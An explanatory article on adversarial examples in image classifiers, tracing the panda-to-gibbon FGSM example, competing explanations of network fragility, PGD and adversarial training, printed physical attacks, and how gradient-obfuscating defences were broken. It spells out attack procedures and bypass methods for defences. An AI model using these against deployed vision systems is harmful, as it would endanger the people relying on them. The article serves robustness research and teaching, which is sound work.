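# The Panda-to-Gibbon Adversarial Example and the Brittleness of Neural Networks

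## How the panda became a gibbon

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, though a person would judge it as before. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, first posted in December 2014, Google researchers Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) created the best-known one by adding a faint, calculated pattern to a photograph of a giant panda. GoogLeNet, one of the best image classifiers of the day, labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy, which looks the same to a person, a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The pair of pictures became the standard illustration of how brittle neural networks can be.

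### What an image classifier computes

A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (its red, green and blue brightness). GoogLeNet takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so its input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. It outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each category in a yearly competition built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network won several parts of that competition in 2014, and its top five guesses included the right label 94% of the time, according to Codewords' *Neural networks are magical*.

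The outputs are the confidence scores, which are all positive and add up to 100%. The category with the highest score is the network's label for the picture. A score of 57.7% for "panda" leaves 42.3% for the other 999 categories combined. Although these scores are customarily called "confidence", a network is not necessarily right in 99% of the cases where its score is 99%.

The network turns its input into an output through layers of weighted sums and other simple operations, with millions of adjustable weights. Training sets these weights using the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is for a given label. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct label. It is zero at 100% confidence and 0.55 at the panda's 57.7%, and it grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. Training also uses the gradient, the list of rates at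 which the loss changes as each weight changes. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. The training program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with another picture.

The same sweep can produce a gradient for the pixels. *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2015) explains that training holds the picture fixed and measures how the score responds to a small change in each weight, while fooling the network involves holding the weights fixed and measuring how the score responds to a small change in each pixel. This requires no new software. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) set out the two problems in parallel. Training looks for weights that make the loss small, while an attack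 looks for a perturbation, a change added to the original input, that makes the loss large. The perturbation must be limited in size, since otherwise one could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon.

### The ostriches of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to fool a large image classifier with imperceptible changes to its input. People had already fooled simpler systems. Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, traces this research back to Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 attack on a spam filter and Biggio's 2013 work on evading classifiers.

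Szegedy's group assumed, as most people in the field would have, that a network that recognises objects well should give the same answer after a tiny change to a photograph, because the change does not alter what the photograph shows. To test this, they chose a wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest change that would produce it, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a deep network, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser (L-BFGS). They used it to minimise a combination of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, while keeping every pixel within the valid range. They then adjusted the balance between the two terms until they found a small change that produced the wrong label.

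It worked every time, on every network they studied. They published ordinary photographs beside copies altered to fool AlexNet, the network whose success in the 2012 ImageNet competition had set off the boom in deep learning. AlexNet labelled every altered copy "ostrich". They had picked the photographs at random and discarded none. Over 64 images, the average root-mean-square distortion, a measure of the typical change per pixel value, was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That is less than two of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values in an ordinary image file.

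The networks' errors depended on the direction of the change to an image, and random noise almost never points in a direction that causes errors. The group's experiments on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small handwritten digits, show the difference. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left the digits barely readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial noise of about 0.06, some sixteen times weaker, reduced accuracy to zero. The contrast was sharper in a small network with two hidden layers, where random noise of 0.1 caused no errors on the training digits and calculated distortions averaging 0.058 caused an error on every one.

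The second surprise was transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half and trained separate networks on each half. Distortions made against a network from the first half also affected its counterpart from the second, but much more weakly. They raised its error to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers scaled the distortions up from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while random noise of that strength still caused less than 3%.

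### Reading the panda figure

The ostrich examples were slow to produce because the optimiser had to run the network many times for each picture. The 2014 panda example needed only one calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues showed it as two images added together to make a third.

The photograph on the left is labelled "panda" at 57.7%. In the middle, after a plus sign and the factor 0.007, is a square of coloured static. This is the pattern before scaling, with every value either +1 or −1, shown at that strength because it would otherwise be invisible. The pattern added to the panda was more than 140 times fainter. GoogLeNet labelled the static on its own "nematode", a kind of worm, at 8.2%. That low score shows that the static is not a hidden picture of a gibbon and doesn't look much like anything to the network. It has its effect only when added to this particular panda. The sum, on the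 right, is labelled "gibbon" at 99.3%.

The perturbation was calculated to raise the loss for the correct label, "panda". The loss rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96, since at most 0.7% of the confidence was left for "panda". Any wrong label would have served equally well, so "gibbon" was an accident. Popular accounts often miss this. OpenAI, introducing the figure to a general audience, described the perturbation as "calculated to make the image be recognized as a gibbon". That would be a targeted attack, like the one that produced the ostriches. It would have required computing the gradient of the loss for "gibbon" and changing the pixels to lower that loss.

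The factor 0.007 is epsilon, the most that any single pixel value may change. This kind of limit is called a max-norm constraint, and it restricts only the size of the largest change, however many pixels change. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" bases the limit on the precision of digital images, which usually store each value in 8 bits, or 256 levels, and discard anything finer. The paper argues that a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change too small for the camera or the file to record.

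According to the figure's caption, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel levels to its own numerical scale. One level would be about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 and about 0.0078 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the caption makes sense if GoogLeNet used the second scale. Goodfellow later clarified in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that he and his co-authors had altered the 32-bit numbers that go into the network, and that the alteration was too small to change the 8-bit version they published. The panda and the "gibbon" on the page are therefore the same image, and a reader who saved the right-hand panel and ran it through GoogLeNet would be testing the unaltered panda. The example is an excellent demonstration of how small a change can fool the network, but someone who can submit only ordinary image files could not use it as an attack.

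### One step up the slope

Goodfellow and colleagues called their calculation the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Its derivation takes a few lines. Write x for the image, η for the perturbation, J for the loss on the correct label, and g for the gradient of J with respect to the pixels. Close to x, the loss behaves almost like a straight-line function:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

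An attacker wants to make the sum on the right as large as possible while keeping every ηᵢ between −ε and +ε. Each term contains its own pixel and no other, so one can settle them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε; where it is negative, −ε. In both cases the attacker uses the full allowance and needs only the sign of the gradient:

adversarial image = x + ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient because, under a max norm, moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. With a limit on straight-line distance instead, the best step would be proportional to g. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as a single training step on one picture, and requires access to the weights.

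FGSM relies on the approximation in the first line. For a model that consists of one weighted sum, such as logistic regression, FGSM gives the most damaging change that the limit allows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that, on a model of this type trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25 raised the error from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is nonlinear, so the approximation could fail well before the pixels have changed by epsilon. It often holds anyway, which the paper cites as its main evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Others have since disputed that explanation.

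### How 0.007 adds up

The paper attributes the model's sensitivity to the number of inputs, which lets changes too small to store alter a classification. Karpathy's post has an example small enough to check by hand. Its classifier has ten inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. For one set of input values, the weighted sum is −3, which the model converts into a 5% probability for class 1. If every input then moves by 0.5, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each adds 0.5 to the sum. Together they raise it by 5, from −3 to 2, and the probability rises to 88%.

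A shift of 0.5 in each input is not subtle. But the number of inputs multiplies the effect, and a photograph has far more than ten. In general, if n inputs have weights of average size m and each input moves by ε in the harmful direction, the sum shifts by ε × m × n. Suppose that GoogLeNet's 150,528 inputs fed a single weighted sum with weights of size 0.01 (a figure chosen for illustration). At an epsilon of 0.007 the shift is

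0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5

In a two-way classifier like Karpathy's, that is enough to take a class from a probability of 0.5% to one of 99.5%.

Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.007, about half the changes push the sum up, the others push it down, and they nearly cancel. The typical remainder grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and here it is 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03. The calculated pattern is therefore about 390 times as effective as random noise of equal strength, though a person would find it hard to tell the two apart. The gap widens as images get larger, because the number of terms increases while the max norm stays the same. Szegedy's group had measured the same contrast between calculated and random changes on the digits.

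### The first measurements and the first defence

For GoogLeNet the paper offers the panda as a demonstration and no overall error rate. Its measurements come from smaller models:

| Model | Images | Epsilon | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (one layer) | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
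| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Maxout networks were a strong design of the period, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. These epsilons are far larger than the panda's. A change of a quarter of the range from black to white is plainly visible. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" defends it on the ground that a pixel in MNIST means "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without trouble. That seems fair for digits, but the error rates were measured with these larger changes and should not be quoted as if they applied to the invisible change in the panda image.

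"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also used FGSM during training, which was practical because the method takes so little computation. In adversarial training, a model learns from correctly labeled adversarial examples made against it. The paper's version gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM counterpart, and it generated new counterparts throughout training because the model's weights kept changing. A maxout network's error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84% in the first experiment, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. When the adversarially trained network did misclassify an attacked digit, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

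"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports two controls that tested whether any disturbance during training would have made the network more robust. One maxout network was trained on digits with epsilon added to or subtracted from each pixel at random, and another on digits with random amounts anywhere in between. Under FGSM the first had an error of 86.2% and the second 90.4%, so the noise had barely helped, if at all. As the arithmetic above shows, random changes mostly cancel, so the network hardly ever meets a difficult case in training.

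Researchers now report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a set limit. The adversarially trained network classified 82.1% of the digits correctly against FGSM, but this is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy at that epsilon. FGSM takes a single step based on a linear approximation of the loss, so a stronger attack could find errors that it misses. Mądry and colleagues advise against using FGSM to evaluate a defence at all.

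## Why such small changes work

Szegedy's group, which got a network to label slightly altered images as ostriches, offered only a tentative guess about the cause. Researchers have since attributed such errors to the arithmetic of weighted sums, the position of the boundaries between classes, patterns in the photographs, and how networks pack information into their layers. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) wrote in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the field had still not reached a consensus.

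### Rare pockets or straight lines

In 2013, Szegedy's group guessed that adversarial examples are distributed like the rational numbers. A number picked at random from the number line is almost never a fraction, yet every number has fractions arbitrarily close to it. Misclassified images might likewise be too rare to turn up in a test set but still lie close to every image in it. The group suspected that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks caused these errors.

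Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made the analogy concrete with a classifier that gets the sign of every irrational number right and the sign of every fraction wrong. It would score perfectly on random numbers, but an arbitrarily small change could fool it. They saw no reason why training should produce such a rule. The analogy also can't be literally true, because a network's output changes continuously with its input. Any image it confidently misclassifies therefore has a small neighbourhood of misclassified images around it.

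Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, but such parts let tiny changes to the input add up. If this explanation is right, the direction of a perturbation should matter much more than the exact point where it lands. To check, they took an image of a handwritten 4 and moved it along the FGSM direction, varying epsilon from negative to positive. The network's scores for the ten digits followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of epsilon. If adversarial examples instead lay in fine pockets, scattered among ordinary inputs like the rational numbers among the reals, right and wrong labels would have alternated. The plot covers only one digit and one network, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea of fine pockets.

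The linear account could also explain transfer. If all networks trained on a task resemble the same linear classifier, a perturbation that lines up with one network's weights will roughly line up with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial examples made against a deep maxout network on two simpler models. One was a one-layer softmax classifier, which is linear up to its final conversion into confidences, and the other was an RBF network, which responds to how close an input is to stored points. When both the deep network and the simpler model were wrong, the softmax classifier gave the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

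With nine wrong labels to choose from, random guessing would produce agreement about 11% of the time, so the 84.6% is good evidence that many of the deep network's mistakes are ones a linear model would make. The 54.3% is harder to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, but some digits look more alike than others, which could lead any two models to the same mistake. They acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every shared error.

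### Does a larger image make things worse?

Tanay and Griffin objected that although the perturbation's effect grows with the number of pixels, so does the weighted sum it has to overturn. They enlarged the handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits required a perturbation with a straight-line length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which works out at about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Having fifty times as many pixels therefore did not make the classifier easier to fool.

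Whether the objection holds in general depends on how fast the clean sum grows. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the relevant ratio is

effect of the perturbation / clean weighted sum = εmn / |w·x|

If the clean sum grows in proportion to n, the ratio stays constant and Tanay and Griffin are right. This happens with enlarged digits, because interpolation turns each pixel into about fifty similar ones that all change the sum in the same direction. But if the positive and negative contributions of a clean image mostly cancel, as those of random noise do, its sum grows only with the square root of n, and so does the ratio. Tanay and Griffin's assumption that the distributions of weights and pixel values stay the same as images grow doesn't rule this out, because random weights centred on zero satisfy it and still produce contributions that cancel.

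Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, describe a case where dimension does matter. They studied untrained convolutional networks with random weights (GoogLeNet is also convolutional). They proved that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step flips the output of a two-way classifier. For typical inputs, the step's length is on the order of 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the number of inputs. For 150,528 inputs, 1/√d is about 1/388. In their proof, the gradient hardly changes over such a short step, so the network is almost linear at that scale. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes the kinked function that GoogLeNet uses.

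Tanay and Griffin's second objection does more damage to the linear account. They made two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. To change its answer for an image from the black class, an attacker must lighten the right half past grey, and by then a person would also see a different image. The classifier is purely linear and has 10,000 inputs, yet it has no adversarial examples. This disproves the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient" to cause them.

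### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin start from the fact that photographs occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. Training determines where the boundary between two classes cuts this sheet, but may barely constrain the angle of the cut. If one class sits at the point (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), a vertical line through the origin separates them at a distance of 1 from each. A line also through the origin but only one degree off horizontal separates them equally well, but its distance from each point is 0.017. A tiny step up or down, a direction in which the data never vary, can then change the class.

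Real data vary a little in most directions, so tilting the boundary reduces accuracy, though perhaps very little. In one calculation, Tanay and Griffin assumed normally distributed data whose spread in the tilting direction was a thousandth of the spread across the boundary. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed the label of only 0.2% of the points.

They attributed strong tilting to overfitting, in which a model fits chance details of its training set. To show this, they replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise. With regularisation, which restrains the weights during training, the classifier's boundary stayed within about 3 degrees of the safest position. Without it, the classifier memorised the noisy images, the boundary tilted by about 87 degrees, and barely visible static could fool the classifier. This static resembled the pattern in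 the panda figure, whereas the perturbations that fool an ordinary linear digit classifier are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7.

Tanay and Griffin therefore guessed that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting. One of their own results does not fit this guess well, because it suggests that a classifier can do well on new data and still be extremely fragile. When they rescaled the pixels before training and tuned the regularisation for the best performance on digits, test error fell to 1.2%, but the boundary was tilted by 95% of a right angle.

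### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the same patterns make networks both accurate and fragile. These patterns, they argued, do predict the label, but people can't see them and a tiny perturbation can reverse them.

Their definitions use a two-class problem in which the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. "How furry is this image?" could be one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

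average of y·f(x) > 0

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ that the attacker may choose for each image:

average of the minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training optimizes a network only for getting labels right, so it does not favor a robust feature over an equally predictive non-robust one.

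To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a new label and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. A photograph that still obviously showed a dog might be labeled "cat" in the new training set. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
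|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, one fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts part of ImageNet into a few broad categories. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, far below even the lowest figure in the table. In the training set for the last row, every dog has the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs look like would get real dogs wrong. The 43.7% must therefore come from the perturbations, and what the network learned from them must also apply to ordinary photographs. The result with random labels is slightly less certain. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that visible features leak into that training set and account for a small amount of the accuracy.

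They also tried the reverse, adjusting the pixels of an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network responded to it internally as it did to an original training image. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy on the normal test set. When they used an ordinary network to guide the adjustments instead, the newly trained network had almost no robustness. So the choice of training images can make a network more robust without any change to the training method.

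One objection was that the second network might just be copying the first, which had in effect chosen the labels. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, an exchange with a critic, Ilyas and colleagues replied that the second network can't be copying the first one's weights, because the experiment works across different architectures. They added that if it copies features, those features must be useful, as they had originally claimed.

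*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that non-robust features cannot be the whole explanation. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and a classifier trained on the perturbed images did not learn to recognise ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result, and now say that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples and that there may be others. Nakkiran's examples also strengthen their case in one respect, because they show that training on images that fool a network does not automatically teach a classifier anything useful.

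Transfer follows naturally from the feature account, because networks trained on similar photographs will find similar predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabelled images made with a network called ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

### Features packed too tightly

More recent work looks at how a network stores its features. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Each active feature slightly changes the readings of others. An ordinary image activates few features at a time, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the sign of each so that they all push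 the same target in the same direction, and the small contributions add up as the pixel changes did in the panda.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how rare the features were, since a model can pack rare features more tightly with little added error. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the model arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and ordinary models had about twice as much interference between features as adversarially trained ones.

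They could test only half of this in ResNet18, a real image classifier, because they could vary the amount of adversarial training but could not directly change or measure superposition. As a proxy for superposition, they used the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The error was smaller on the more robust versions of ResNet18, which they interpreted as less superposition. They could think of no other cause, but activity dominated by a few strong directions would also be easy to rebuild, even if the remaining features were tightly packed.

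In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that squeeze many classes through few dimensions. They predicted the most damaging perturbation from the overlaps between class directions. A standard attack found perturbations that closely matched the prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

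Stevinson and colleagues also tested whether attacks made for one network worked on others. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations linking all the classes forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. In image classifiers with a narrow final layer, the overlaps between features still predicted how an attack would affect the scores of uninvolved classes. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between overlap and effect was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but they do not claim that it is necessary.

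*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) connected superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of toy model but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones representing non-robust features. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary models kept all 100 at two of the levels. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack. However, the set-up nearly guarantees this result, because the attacker could change an input by 10% of its average length, roughly 1 unit, and no weak feature was ever larger than 0.2. The toy models also reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so the experiment can't show that the discarded features would have helped with classification.

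### Classes that fill image space

Salvatore and colleagues start from the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They define a class's perceptual manifold as all the inputs that the network places in that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the "cat" manifold, they begin with random static and follow the gradient until the network classifies the image as a cat with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary network, the samples still look like static.

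They then estimated how many independent directions the samples spread over. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. An ordinary network's manifolds had about 3,060 dimensions, while natural images of a class had about 10. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, a photograph of a dog is unlikely to be far from it. In a simplified model that used ellipsoids as manifolds, the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rose from very low to the full 3,072.

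Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher when the manifolds had fewer dimensions. Even the most robust networks had manifolds of about 250 dimensions by the first measure. In a few of their classes with especially low dimension, the samples began to look like recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

The link between high dimension and fragility is a correlation, and the sampling method may produce part of it. Each sample starts as static spread over all 3,072 dimensions. If a fragile network becomes confident after only a slight change to the static, the finished samples will be almost as spread out. The high dimension would then be a symptom of fragility rather than its cause. Training a network specifically to have low-dimensional manifolds would be a better test of cause and effect, but none of the 18 networks was trained that way.

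### Which explanations fit together

The pocket and linear accounts contradict each other, and the straight-line experiment favours the linear one. Several of the other accounts are compatible with each other. A predictive pattern that varies very little between photographs is easy to reverse, which makes it a non-robust feature. A boundary that relies on it will also run close to the data, as in Tanay and Griffin's account. Stevinson and colleagues treat superposition as a refinement of the linear account. In their view, linearity lets an attacker follow the gradient, and the overlaps between features determine which directions are sensitive.

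The overfitting and non-robust-feature explanations are harder to reconcile. A network trained on the perturbations scored well above chance on new photographs, which it should not have done if the perturbations exploited only accidents of the training set. Overfitting may still explain adversarial examples like Nakkiran's.

Ilyas and colleagues also disagree with the superposition researchers about where brittleness comes from. They locate it in the data, so a network with ample room for its features would still learn brittle patterns because they help it classify. Stevinson and colleagues think the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which features it overlaps with. In line with this view, Gorton and Lewis argue that the perturbations in the mislabelled-image experiment activate mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another, and that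 the new network learns from those mixtures. Removing superposition from a full-sized classifier and then attacking it would help settle the disagreement. The closest test so far used the CIFAR-10 classifiers with ten dimensions for ten classes. Attacks still succeeded, although overlap in the final layer now predicted little about the form they took. Overlap in earlier layers may have been responsible, so the result counts against only the simplest version of the superposition account.

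Daniely and Mehalel proved that a small gradient step can flip the output of a network with random weights, so a network can be fragile without having learned any features or overfitted any data. But two networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients, so there is no reason to expect a perturbation made for one to fool the other. High dimension and near-linearity may be enough to make a network fragile, but whether a perturbation transfers between networks seems to depend on what they learn from similar data.

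## Stronger attacks, defences and language models

FGSM takes only a single step, so it can miss damaging perturbations where the loss function is curved. A network that withstands FGSM may therefore still fail against a slightly more thorough attack.

### Many small steps

An obvious way to strengthen FGSM is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested this on Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), changing each pixel value by one brightness level (out of 255) at a time. When the total change to each value was limited to four levels, the network still labelled 33.3% of photographs correctly after FGSM but only 12.7% after five small steps. The two figures come from different random samples of 102 photographs, so the comparison is rough. With a limit of eight levels, the network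 labelled no photographs correctly after a version of the attack that aimed for the class it rated least likely.

The standard iterated attack is now projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both attack and defence. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within epsilon of the original image.
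2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Find any pixel that is now more than epsilon from its original value and set it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat from step 2, using a fresh gradient each time.

If epsilon is 8 levels and a pixel starts at 100, it can take any value from 92 to 108. When α is 2, a step up from 107 takes the pixel to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel can move back down, which is impossible in FGSM because it takes only one step.

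The loss has many separate peaks within the limit, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's results depend on where it starts. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images, and the runs ended far apart but at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist.

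### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues also wrote adversarial training as a single problem. With θ for the network's weights, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss, it is

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The attacker maximises the loss by finding the most damaging perturbation for the current weights, and the defender looks for weights that make this maximum loss as small as possible. Training runs PGD on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. A small loss at the true maximum for an image would guarantee that no perturbation within the limit could fool the network on it, but PGD only approximates that maximum, so training doesn't provide this guarantee.

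On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, their network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. An FGSM test alone would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although networks of the same size were useful classifiers after ordinary training.

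Networks trained only on FGSM examples can fail completely against stronger attacks. For any given weights, FGSM produces one perturbation per image, and a network can learn to resist these while remaining vulnerable to others within the limit. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way at 12/255 correctly classified 80.23% of clean images but 0.00% under a standard suite of stronger attacks. At 2/255, where the loss can curve less within the limit, the same kind of training produced a network that correctly classified 74.72% of images under attack. A modified one-step method achieved 32.13% at the larger limit, so one-step training can work if this kind of overfitting is prevented.

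### Printed photographs

The attacks described so far feed altered pixel values directly into the network. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether perturbations would still work after being printed and photographed. They printed clean and altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a handheld phone, cropped the pictures automatically and gave them to Inception v3.

With FGSM and a limit of 16 levels, the network labelled 36.4% of the altered photographs correctly, compared with 79.8% of the clean ones. Accuracy on the digital versions was 36.3%, so printing had hardly weakened the attack. It weakened the stronger iterated attacks more. The one that aimed for the least likely class cut accuracy to 1.0% on the digital files, but only to 60.0% on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks depend on finer patterns, which printing and photography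 destroy more easily.

The 2016 printing experiment used photos taken indoors and roughly straight on. An attacker can allow for harsher conditions by including them when calculating the pattern. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes altered road signs that fooled classifiers in drive-by tests, as well as 3D-printed adversarial objects. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the printing experiment with a newer phone and found that plain FGSM and PGD patterns no longer worked. Patterns calculated to allow for the printing distortion did work, often reducing accuracy to zero. The 2016 success of plain FGSM may therefore have depended on the equipment, but attackers who account for the distortion remain a threat.

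### How defences fell

FGSM and PGD both need a useful gradient, and many proposed defences worked by making the gradient unusable. Some passed the image through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient, some altered the image at random, and others ran it through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The damaging perturbations still existed, but the usual attacks could no longer find them.

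Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits the defenders had set. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy when tested without additional adversarial training.

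They got around a cleaning step by running it normally when computing the output and treating it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This works because a cleaned image closely resembles the original, so the gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many small steps. Against random alterations, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not hide gradients, and it still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attacks.

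They also listed checks for a hidden gradient. Iterated attacks should beat one-step attacks, and an attacker who knows the weights should beat one who does not. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, since it could replace the whole image. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably at fault and the measured robustness can't be trusted.

After this, researchers expected a defence to face an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that particular defence. But defenders had little incentive to attack their own work well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences whose authors had attempted adaptive evaluations. They found no single strategy that worked on all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

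Standard tests are still useful for catching weak evaluations. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks and needs no tuning. A network counts as correct on an image only if all four attacks fail. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had 51.31% accuracy under fifty steps of PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack.

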